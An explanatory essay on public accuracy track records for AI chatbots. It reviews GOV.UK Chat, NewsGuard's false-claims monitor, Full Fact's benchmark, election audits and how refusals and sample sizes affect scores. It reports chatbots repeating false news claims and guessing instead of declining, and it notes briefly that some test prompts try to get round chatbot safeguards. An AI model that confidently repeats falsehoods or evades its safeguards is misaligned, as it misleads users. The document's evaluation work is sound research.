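# Public accuracy track records for AI systems, and whether anyone uses them

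## What is a public accuracy track record, and how could one make a difference?

A public accuracy track record is a published, dated series of scores for the accuracy of one source's claims. The source may be an economic forecaster, a newspaper columnist, a politician or, more recently, an AI system that answers factual questions. Supporters hope that readers will learn which sources to trust, and that sources will take more care once anyone can look up their scores. Few researchers have tested whether either happens with AI systems. Most of the evidence comes from older attempts to score other things, such as hospitals, restaurants, pundits and news sites.

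A question about a benefit shows what users lack today. In 2026 the British government launched GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant in its GOV.UK app that answers only from official guidance. That May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which writes tax guidance for people on low incomes, asked it some common questions. One was whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back the winter fuel payment, a government contribution to heating bills. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the reply opened with a confident no. That is correct for someone who lives on the pension alone. But whether the payment must be given back depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 in rental income would owe money. Further down, the reply suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, though a hurried reader might not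 get that far.

Such a reader has no way to look up how often GOV.UK Chat got benefit questions right last month. The government has published one accuracy figure, 90 per cent across all topics. LITRG's own test, on a much smaller sample, suggested lower accuracy on tax. One answer, about capital gains tax on a house given to a sister, was plainly wrong.

### The four parts of a record

To keep a track record, someone collects a source's claims, checks each against something independent of the source, scores it by a fixed rule, and publishes the dated scores under the source's name. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes much the same process for public figures.

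Collecting the claims comes first because whoever picks them can decide the result. An honest record needs either every claim or a sample that the source did not help choose.

The published guidance pages already provide an independent reference for checking GOV.UK Chat's answers. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service team that built the assistant, reports that subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and that an answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard of published guidance. The winter fuel answer would probably fail this strict rule, but might well pass a looser one that gave credit for a true first line. If the rule could change from month to month, a vendor (the company or public body that offers the system to users) could raise its score without improving any answers.

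The rule also has to cover questions a system doesn't answer. GOV.UK Chat answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If its 90 per cent accuracy figure counts only the answers it gave, then about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer. Anyone comparing it with an assistant that never declines a question would want both the answer rate and the accuracy rate.

Each track record should cover one deployed system, meaning the product people use, including its model, search tool, instructions and settings. A single record for a whole company could hide differences between its products. *Can you trust AI?*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, compared Google's AI Overviews, which appear above search results, with its Gemini chatbot. The Overviews did better on legal, health and diet questions, while Gemini did better on money, consumer rights and travel.

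Several things resemble a track record without being one. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, compared AI models' answers to more than 22,000 synthetic "citizen queries" with the text of GOV.UK. One model got the rules wrong for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. The study is large, but it measured accuracy only once, and it tested the underlying models rather than the finished products most people use. If the Institute repeats the test as it updates the questions, the results could form a series.

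A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, gives a vendor a figure to publish at launch. GOV.UK Chat's 90 per cent is similar to such a figure. The Government Digital Service also published an earlier figure of 76 per cent, so there are two results over time. But it built the assistant to adopt new models as they become available, and after each change the public cannot tell whether the old figure still holds.

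Some systems will, on request, give a confidence figure for a single answer, such as "95 per cent sure". The figure comes from the system itself and concerns one claim. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer. A "95 per cent" label is reliable only if about 95 per cent of the answers that carry it are right, a property called calibration, which nobody can check without scoring past answers.

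The same help page asks users to check important information, and most assistants carry a notice that they can make mistakes. The wording is the same whether an assistant gets one answer in five wrong or one in five hundred, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. People also cannot act on the notice consistently, because there is so much to check. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites earlier work in which nearly 90 per cent of utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking.

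### Two routes from a score to better answers

The idea that published scores can work in two ways comes from health care. Berwick, James and Coye (2003), in *Connections between quality measurement and improvement*, described a "selection" pathway, in which people use the data to choose among competing providers, and a "change" pathway, in which providers alter how they deliver care. They thought neither worked reliably at the time, because the people who might have chosen lacked the skill, knowledge and motivation to use the data, and health care organisations lacked the capacity to lead change. The equivalents for AI systems are user choice, in which users move to better-scored systems, and vendor response, in which vendors alter their systems whether or not users look at the record.

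For a public track record to change which AI system someone uses, that person has to know the record exists, understand it, believe it, find it relevant, be able to switch, and then switch. Each of these steps has failed somewhere in the history of public scoring.

Many patients don't know that quality reports exist. The Healthcare Value Hub's *Quality Measures Publicly Reporting* cites a survey of chronically ill people in which 26 per cent knew of hospital quality reports and 16 per cent knew of reports on physicians. People may also not understand what is published. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, observe that most American shoppers do not grasp what "calorie" or "carbohydrate" means on a food label. Whether users believe a track record is harder to document, but they might reasonably discount a 90 per cent accuracy score that the operator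 gave itself.

A track record's relevance depends on what the user wants. *Effect of Publicly Reporting Performance Data of Medicine Use on Injection Use*, a study of public data on doctors' prescribing, points out that patients who like injections will not hold a high injection rate against the doctor. Some chatbot users may likewise care more about speed or a pleasant manner than about accuracy. Others may care about accuracy but have no alternative. Fung and colleagues found that workplace hazard labels had little impact partly because workers had few other jobs to go to. An employee whose firm has licensed only one AI assistant is in a similar position.

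If seven in ten users got past each of the six links, about twelve in a hundred would reach the end. That may still be enough to matter. Since 1997, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. According to Fung and colleagues, high-graded restaurants gained revenue, C-graded ones lost it, hygiene improved and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell. Restaurant managers notice even small changes in business, and diners see the grade as they decide where to eat. Hospital report cards, by contrast, reach patients who are often choosing in a hurry, within the limits of their insurance, and who mostly ask their doctor anyway.

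Fung and colleagues describe an "action cycle" in which an organisation discloses information, users take it in and act on it, and the organisation notices what users did and responds. In this cycle, the vendor's response comes last and depends on the earlier steps. Their own examples suggest that organisations can respond sooner. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures on their releases came out, when users had no figures to react to.

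A hospital experiment in Wisconsin separates the routes more clearly. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) followed 24 hospitals in a public report, alongside others that received a private report or none. Eight of the publicly scored hospitals began with worse-than-expected results in obstetrics, and two years later only one still had them. In each comparison group, well over half of the poor performers had not improved. The study found no shift in market share towards the better-rated hospitals. Eight hospitals is a small sample, and the publicly scored group was not random. Still, the result fits what the hospitals had expected, that the report would affect their public image but not their market share. A vendor can therefore respond to a score to protect its reputation, even if no customer leaves.

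Vendor response requires fewer steps than user choice. The vendor has to see the score, expect to gain or lose from it, and be able to improve what it measures. That ability can be limited. Fung and colleagues point out that a carmaker with a design cycle of three to four years cannot react quickly when buyers turn away from cars that roll over. Software changes faster, but many AI products are built on another company's model. The Government Digital Service can rewrite GOV.UK Chat's instructions, improve its search or switch models, but the chatbot runs on Anthropic's Claude, whose behavior is largely up to Anthropic.

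### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

After choosing a system, a user still has to decide whether to follow each of its answers. Studies of this decision distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a user's belief that a system will be right, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user follows an answer. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Following a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

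Trust and reliance are only loosely connected. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for its users to understand fully. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, so a user who doubts a chatbot may still act on its answer because the telephone helpline is busy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and concluded that measures of trust are a poor guide to whether reliance is appropriate.

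Suppose, for example, that two users ask a chatbot the same 100 questions about government services, and it gets 80 right. Each user either follows an answer or checks it against the official guidance, which always gives the correct answer.

| Out of 100 answers | Wary user | Trusting user |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right answer | 72 | 79 |
| Follows a wrong answer (overreliance) | 3 | 16 |
| Looks up an answer that was right (underreliance) | 8 | 1 |
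| Looks up an answer that was wrong | 17 | 4 |

The trusting user relies on the chatbot more and ends up with 16 mistakes, compared with 3 for the wary user. She treats 83 answers appropriately, and the wary user 89. She also makes 20 fewer trips to the guidance pages, which might be worth the extra mistakes for passport photo sizes but not for a tax bill. A campaign that turned wary users into trusting ones would look like a success on any trust questionnaire, even though those users would make more mistakes.

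Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six questions each and a chatbot that was right on three of them. Everyone could also search the web. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and trust made no detectable difference over all six questions. Trusting a chatbot that is wrong half the time has unusually little benefit, but trust would help overall with a system that was right nine times in ten. The researchers asked about trust after the task, so the answers may partly reflect how it had gone.

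A track record could help the trusting user by moving her to a more accurate assistant. If the new one was right on 95 questions out of 100, she would make at most five mistakes without changing any of her habits. An average is enough for choosing between systems, but it does little to help someone choose between one system's answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of losing out: following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and failing to tell the cases where it beats one's own judgement from the cases where it does not. The paper suggests that showing people a system's accuracy on test data could correct a mistaken belief about how often it is right. A published record would supply the same kind of number, but it would not show which answers are right. Someone who reads "80 per cent" and so follows 80 answers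 in 100, without knowing which are right, will accept about 16 wrong ones, the same number as the trusting user.

A more detailed record could help a user decide which answers to check. Suppose that half of the 100 questions concern passports, where the chatbot gets 48 of 50 right, and half concern tax, where it gets 32 of 50. A user who sees the scores by topic can follow every passport answer, look up every tax answer, and finish with two mistakes. If she looked up 50 answers at random, she would finish with about ten.

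## Which public records of AI accuracy exist, and what do they show?

Several organisations publish accuracy scores for AI systems, though most have done so only once or twice. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, has repeated its test since July 2024. The details it has published show how much a headline figure can depend on the month of the test and on what counts as a failure.

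### NewsGuard's test of false news claims

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests chatbots on claims from a catalogue of provably false claims that the company's analysts have found online. In each round, analysts pick ten claims about politics, health, international affairs, and companies and brands, and give every chatbot three prompts per claim, or 30 in total. The first prompt asks neutrally about the claim, as an "innocent user" would. The second assumes the claim is true and asks for more detail. The third imitates a "malign actor" trying to get misinformation out of the chatbot, and sometimes includes instructions for getting round its safeguards. Analysts class each reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A reply that repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution counts as misinformation.

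In June 2025, social media users posted a flight-tracking screenshot as evidence that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during the Israel-Iran war. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, traced the flight numbers and found that none of the planes had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether the flight data showed such a flight, and six repeated the claim as fact. The *Telegraph* and an Australian news site, which NewsGuard gives trust scores of 75 and 100 out of 100, had also carried the story, so a chatbot could have picked up the falsehood from usually reliable sources.

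Some observers have objected that the leading and malign prompts are there to provoke falsehoods. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard replies that real users do have agendas and that propagandists do use chatbots to produce false claims in bulk. That is a fair defence of the test, but a 35 per cent failure rate would not mean that chatbots answer 35 per cent of ordinary news questions falsely, because every prompt concerns a falsehood already in circulation and only one in three comes from a neutral user. If a chatbot declines to write propaganda for the malign actor without debunking the claim, the published rules count its reply as a non-response.

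### Why false claims rose while the fail rate fell

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), published in September, led with the finding that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 per cent of replies in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. A NewsGuard press release (2025) from the same day also gave a broader "fail rate", which counts non-responses as well as false claims. That rate fell from 49 per cent to 35 per cent over the same period.

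Between August 2024 and August 2025, chatbots became more likely both to repeat false claims and to debunk them, because they stopped declining to answer. In 2024, they repeated the false claim in 18% of replies, debunked it in 51% and gave no answer in 31%. A year later, they always answered, repeating the claim in 35% of replies and debunking it in 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to vendors giving their chatbots web access and letting them respond to more prompts.

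Whether users gained depends on how much worse a false answer is for them than no answer. A false answer may stop someone from looking elsewhere. If it does at least twice as much harm as no answer, the cautious chatbots of 2024 did less harm overall, but if the two are equally harmful, the chatbots of 2025 did less.

The figures also yield a guess rate, the share of the questions a system did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. It rose from 37 per cent to 100 per cent. Users in 2025 got correct information more often, but when a chatbot didn't have it, it gave a wrong answer without warning.

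The choice of month matters as well. The monitor's first round was in July 2024, and MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reported that the chatbots repeated false claims 30 per cent of the time. Measured from that month, the rise to August 2025 is only five points. Measured from NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), it is a fall of five points. Here are six of the rounds, in per cent of replies:

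| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 41 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 | 49 |
| December 2024 | 40 | 22 | 38 | 62 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 | 40 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 |

The clearest trend is the fall in non-answers, from about three in ten replies to none. Debunks became more common, though unevenly. The rate of false claims rose and fell with no clear trend. Between July and August 2025 alone it rose 15 points, nearly as much as over the full year reported in the headline.

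The results swing partly because the analysts choose new claims for each round, and some months supply harder ones. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July's good result may reflect a quieter month for breaking news. In June, when the Israel-Iran war began and a gunman shot two Minnesota lawmakers, false stories spread before reporters could check them. The theme can change too. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a fail rate of 24 per cent on claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The fail rate in June was 40 per cent, but these figures alone don't show whether the chatbots had got worse or the claims harder.

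The two counts can also give very different impressions of the same product. Reuters' *DeepSeek's chatbot achieves 17% accuracy, trails Western rivals in NewsGuard audit* described an audit in which DeepSeek repeated false claims 30 per cent of the time and gave vague or unhelpful answers another 53 per cent. Its fail rate of 83 per cent put it tenth out of 11, but most of those failures were vague or unhelpful answers, and its share of false claims equalled the average for the ten chatbots in the monitor's first round.

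### The scores of individual chatbots

For most of the monitor's first year, NewsGuard published only averages. It named the chatbots when it released the August 2025 scores, and The Decoder, a technology news site, listed most of the scores. Inflection's Pi had the worst result, with false claims in 57 per cent of its replies. The rate was 47 per cent for Perplexity, 40 per cent for both ChatGPT and Meta AI, 37 per cent for both Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat, 17 per cent for Google's Gemini and 10 per cent for Anthropic's Claude.

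Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so these percentages reflect small numbers of replies. Pi gave 17 false replies and Claude gave three, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Gemini gave five, and a difference of two replies is slim evidence for preferring either Gemini or Claude.

The average rate of false replies doubled in a year, but the change varied by chatbot. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and gave 14 false replies out of 30 a year later. Gemini went from two false replies to five. The rates for Claude and Le Chat did not change.

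By 2026 NewsGuard had moved to quarterly rounds with 11 chatbots, including DeepSeek. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time, within the range of earlier rounds. The page for the next round, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), lists the chatbots but gives no score. Readers have to fill in a form to download the report, which a researcher will do but someone wondering whether to ask Copilot or Gemini about a news story probably won't.

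### Full Fact's daily questions

For the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading AI models every day and record the replies. NewsGuard uses new claims in each round. Because Full Fact's questions stay the same, they cannot be the reason an answer changes. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, outsiders will be able to audit the project, and the charity will publish the results in full.

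Full Fact scores the replies on five criteria. Factuality is whether the claims are right and fairly represent the evidence. Transparency is whether the chatbot admits uncertainty and cites good sources. Timeliness is whether the information is current, and consistency is whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings. Civic responsibility is whether the replies are balanced on questions that matter to democracy.

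Full Fact published the first results in 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, after ten weeks of daily questions, or about 70 replies to each question from each chatbot. The team scored the replies to 22 questions by hand. Some were simple factual queries, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The appendix gives the questions, the full analysis and Full Fact's own benchmark answers, so readers can see what the replies were scored against.

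Full Fact called the overall picture mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented an old policy or figure as current. Several gave a single answer where rules differ among the four nations of the United Kingdom, such as on prescription charges, which patients pay in England but not in Wales. One failed to give a coherent answer.

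These results look much better than NewsGuard's, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard picks falsehoods that are spreading at the time, while many of Full Fact's questions have a settled answer on an official website. An earlier Full Fact project showed that a chatbot can do well on settled questions and still mistake a recent fake photograph for a real one.

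In February 2026, reporters at the charity Full Fact began asking chatbots about the claims they were checking, just before publishing their articles. They counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models they asked treated an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, mistook a fire in Saudi Arabia for one in Tel Aviv. Full Fact did not give the number of questions it asked, so its count cannot be compared with NewsGuard's percentages.

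The reporters repeated their questions after publication, and many answers had changed. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now got it right, but two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated image of the Earth as a genuine photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok withdrew a remark it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly said he was not the mayor of New York. Several corrected answers cited Full Fact's own articles. Fact checkers who score chatbots are therefore also supplying some of the answers, so chatbots will score better a week after a fact check is published than the day before.

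In the trial, Full Fact scored models through developer APIs rather than the apps most people use, because outsiders cannot tell which version of a model the public apps run. It chose three Gemini models and took whatever versions of ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 it was given. The ChatGPT app might have given different answers to the same questions.

### Audits of news and election answers

The BBC tested AI assistants on news questions in early 2025, and The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* reported that the BBC planned to repeat the study. It did so later that year in a larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. According to results quoted by the blog Status-Q (2025), 20 per cent of responses had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant issues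 of some kind in 76 per cent of its responses, more than double the rate of the other assistants.

Much of Gemini's 76 per cent came from poor sourcing, so the figure does not measure how often Gemini got its facts wrong. In BBC research published at the same time, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six commercial chatbots on news as it emerged and found large differences between regions of the world. The chatbots also drew on distinct sets of sources. Accuracy fell sharply when the questions were imperfect. Records built on carefully worded questions may therefore overstate accuracy in everyday use, since people in a hurry often misremember a name or a date. About a tenth of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, and about half of them say they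 have seen information there that they believed was inaccurate.

Two studies published before the November 2026 US midterm elections tested chatbots on voting and politics, and their headline figures differ widely. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on a range of news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 per cent contained at least one factual error.

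In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, tested six models on questions a voter might ask. It found that 12 per cent of responses could mislead users in a way that might affect their ability to vote. Another 16 per cent were accurate but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline or how to prove their identity. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

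Within a few months, an American could have read that chatbots get 90 per cent, 36 per cent or 12 per cent of election answers wrong. The 90 per cent figure includes every answer with a bias or sourcing problem, even if its facts were right. The gap between 36 and 12 per cent may come from differences in the questions, since "when is the deadline to register?" has a clearer answer than most questions about politics. The two studies also tested different models.

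Studies also disagree about which product is best. ISD rated 89 per cent of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 84 per cent of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash as accurate, specific and complete. The other four models scored between 61 and 66 per cent, with Claude's Sonnet 4.6 at 64. A year earlier, in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, Claude did best, Gemini came second, and ChatGPT repeated false claims four times as often as Claude. Gemini came last in the BBC and EBU study that autumn. Perplexity was second from last in NewsGuard's test, but Which? ranked it first in its consumer tests. ChatGPT, which almost half of the AI users in the Which? survey used, had the second-lowest score in those tests.

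The closest thing to a consistent result is that Meta's products rank low. Meta AI came last in the Which? ranking and joint third from last among the scores The Decoder listed, and Muse Spark came last in ISD's ranking.

Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in a chatbot's ability across subjects. A chatbot may be good at resisting fake news but poor at registration deadlines, so someone who wants help with voting should use ISD's scores rather than NewsGuard's. Some of the disagreement arises because vendors replaced their models between studies. A user needs to know the subject and date of each test to interpret its scores, but news reports usually lead with the ranking.

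### Laboratory tests, leaderboards and forecasts

AI developers and testing firms keep their own scores, mostly for models rather than finished products. One recent test measures reliability, as Full Fact's daily questions are also meant to do. Humanity's First Exam (Kelly et al., 2026), published by Google researchers in November 2026, is a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right on every repeat of a question and on close variants of it. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the highest consistency score was 92.4 per cent, achieved by a model from one of Google's rivals.

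Most published tests score only one answer per question, so they probably overstate the systems' accuracy. When the Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British public services, every model's accuracy varied greatly from answer to answer, with a long tail of poor answers. Giving the models examples to follow, a common way to improve answers, made their replies shorter and less accurate.

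Leaderboards are easier to keep up to date. Google's FACTS leaderboard and AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, both rank models on factual accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's guess rate, which it calls the "hallucination rate". Readers could have used that figure to tell the 2024 chatbots in NewsGuard's test from the 2025 ones at a glance. But a leaderboard normally gives each new model its own row, and a chatbot that someone has used for two years will have run on several models. To piece together its accuracy history, the user would have to find out which models it ran on and when they changed.

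In forecasting tests, events determine the right answer, whereas in all the other tests somebody has to decide it. If an AI system gives a 70 per cent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month, the bank's decision settles the question, and no model can have seen the answer in its training data. Metaculus, a forecasting website, scores AI systems this way in its FutureEval project, and the Forecasting Research Institute does the same in ForecastBench. Both compare the systems with skilled human forecasters. One forecast proves very little, since an event given a 70 per cent chance should fail to happen three times in ten, so the scores are meaningful only after many questions have resolved. They also measure only forecasting, and a system that is excellent at predicting interest rates could still get this year's tax threshold wrong.

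### Track records and snapshots

Few of these tests amount to a track record. Most are snapshots, single tests of the products or models available at the time.

| Test | What the testers ask | How often | Systems named? | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, AI False Claims Monitor | Ten false news claims, each put in three ways | Monthly from July 2024, quarterly by 2026 | Scores by name for August 2025 | False claims in over 28% of replies (January 2026) |
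| Full Fact, Trust Benchmark | The same questions each day, 22 of them scored by hand | Daily, with a series of reports over a year | Aims to tell the public which tools to trust | Mostly accurate, with outdated and over-general answers (2026) |
| BBC and EBU | Questions about the news | Two studies in 2025 | Yes | Major accuracy problems in 20% of responses |
| Stanford HAI | Emerging news | One study, 2026 | Six commercial chatbots | Large differences between regions |
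| Forum AI | Over 3,100 questions on news topics | One study, 2026 | Yes | Factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers |
| ISD | Questions about voting in the US | One study, 2026 | Yes | 61% to 89% of responses accurate and complete |
| Which? | Consumer questions | One test | Yes | Perplexity first, Meta AI last |
| Humanity's First Exam | 544 easy questions, with repeats and variants | One set of results, 2026 | Yes | Best consistency score 92.4% |

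NewsGuard's monitor is dated and follows a fixed rule, but for most of its life it has published results for the industry as a whole, not for individual products. For Copilot or Le Chat, readers can compare only August 2024 with August 2025, which is too little to tell a trend from an easy or difficult month. Full Fact's benchmark is better designed for following one product because its questions stay the same, but Full Fact had issued only the first report by autumn 2026. The BBC has run its test at least twice and could turn it into a series. ForecastBench and FutureEval are full track records for forecasting, as long as readers can tell which system made each forecast.

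The rest are snapshots, which can go out of date quickly. In August 2024 Perplexity had a perfect score on NewsGuard's test, but the public did not know because NewsGuard was still withholding the chatbots' names. A year later, Perplexity was the second-worst chatbot on the same test.

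## How hard is it to keep an honest record of a system that keeps changing?

Perplexity's bad result on NewsGuard's test in August 2025 could reflect a worse product, harder claims or bad luck. Anyone who keeps a track record has to separate these explanations before blaming the vendor. Luck is the easiest to account for, because its likely size depends on how many answers the testers grade.

### How many answers a score needs

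In August 2025 Claude repeated a false claim in three replies out of 30, or 10 per cent. With ten other claims of the same difficulty, the count might have been one or six. A 95 per cent interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count. If the underlying rate is p, n replies should contain about np false ones, with a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)), and the interval includes every p for which np is within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed count.

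Three false replies in 30 give an interval of 3.5 to 25.6 per cent for the true rate. At 25.6 per cent, the expected count is 7.7 with a standard deviation of 2.4, so three is 1.96 standard deviations below that. At 3.5 per cent, the expected count is about one with a standard deviation of one, so three is about two standard deviations above that. ChatGPT, with 12 false replies in 30, has an interval of 24.6 to 57.7 per cent. Perplexity had no false replies in August 2024 and 14 a year later. Its interval rose from 0 to 11 per cent to 30 to 64 per cent, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the increase.

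Rankings are less reliable than single scores. If ten chatbots all had an underlying rate of 35 per cent, the best and worst would typically finish about 27 points apart over 30 prompts. The actual gap in August 2025 was 47 points, so some chatbots were better than others, but the order in the middle of the table means little.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because NewsGuard puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways. A chatbot that has found a good debunk can use it all three times, so the 30 replies carry less information than replies to 30 unrelated questions would. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for families of four similar questions. The 12 best models had correlations between 0.09 and 0.20, where 0 means that results within a family are unrelated and 1 means that a model passes or fails the whole family. With groups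 of size m and a correlation of r, n answers carry about as much information as n/(1+(m−1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.20, NewsGuard's 30 replies are equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and Claude's interval widens to 3 to 29 per cent. If the three replies always agreed, the sample would effectively be ten claims, and the interval would run from 2 to 40 per cent.

The exam shows how little precision repeated questions can add. Each model gave 3,264 answers. If those answers were independent, the margin of error on the top model's 97.8 per cent would be about half a point. The published margin is 1.5 points, about what 370 independent answers would give. Full Fact's daily questions have the same limitation. With 70 replies to each question, the results describe performance on those questions very well, but there are only 22 of them.

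Comparing two systems takes more graded answers than scoring one. With the usual tolerances (a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference that isn't there and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one), each system needs about 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)² graded answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies.

| True accuracy of the two systems | Graded answers needed from each |
|---|---|
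| 60% and 90% | about 30 |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 |
| 85% and 90% | about 680 |
| 90% and 92% | about 3,200 |

Halving the accuracy gap between two systems roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to tell them apart. At 30 prompts a month, a tester would need almost nine years to distinguish a system that is 90 per cent accurate from one that is 92 per cent accurate. Putting the same questions to both systems can reduce the number needed. If exactly one of them is right on only six questions in every hundred, about 1,200 questions are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows AI researchers how to calculate this kind of precision for their own tests.

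A small test can therefore still warn people off a bad product, but it cannot rank good ones, which is what most users would want it for as the leading systems become closer in accuracy.

### What to do with "I don't know"

Not everyone agrees on what to count, and a refusal to answer can be scored in several defensible ways. If a bold system and a cautious one each face 100 questions, how they compare may depend on how refusals are scored.

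| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 24 | 5 |
| Declined | 16 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Guess rate | 60% (24 of 40) | 9% (5 of 55) |
| Points, if a wrong answer costs 1 | 36 | 40 |
| Points, if a wrong answer costs 3 | −12 | 30 |
| Points, if a wrong answer costs 9 | −156 | 0 |

The bold system has higher accuracy but also a higher guess rate than the cautious one, and real models differ in the same way. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced Artificial Analysis's test, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly and had a guess rate of 81 per cent. Anthropic's much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16 per cent correctly, with a guess rate of 26 per cent. Out of 100 questions, that is about 49 wrong answers from GPT-5 and 22 from Haiku.

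The guess rate can mislead too. A third system that answered all 100 questions, 95 of them correctly, would have a guess rate of 100 per cent, yet it would make no more mistakes than the cautious system and give more than twice as many right answers. Readers can calculate any of these scores from the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, but they can't work out those numbers from a single percentage.

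Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of scoring also makes models worse. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with even a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so developers who tune models to do well on them will produce models that guess.

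Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and take off t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for declining. Suppose a system has a probability p of being right. If it answers, it can expect p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points. That is more than zero when p(1−t) > (1−p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t, so answering pays only when the system is more confident than the threshold. A threshold of one half makes a mistake cost one point, three quarters makes it cost three, and nine tenths makes it cost nine. (The paper prints two points for three quarters, which is a slip.)

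In the example above, the bold system scores higher as long as the deduction for a wrong answer is less than about 0.8 of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 44 per cent. That may be a reasonable deduction for pub quiz questions. The cautious system is a much better choice for a tax bill, where a wrong answer can mean a penalty and "I don't know" means a phone call.

Kalai and colleagues want testers to state a confidence threshold in each question, so that a system can decline to answer when its confidence is too low. They point out that without a stated threshold, no single model will be best at every threshold unless it is always right. Their proposal suits a benchmark better than a track record, because ordinary users do not tell a chatbot to answer only if it is 75 per cent sure, and a test that did so would not measure the product as people use it. A record-keeper can ask plain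 questions, publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, and show the scores under a few different penalties for wrong answers.

The questions in Humanity's First Exam are harmless and easy, so Kelly and colleagues counted every refusal as a failure. Only Anthropic's models refused any, and the rule lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the exam's main measure by more than four points. But it hardly affected the ranking. When the researchers instead counted refusals and technical failures as correct, only three pairs of adjacent models swapped places.

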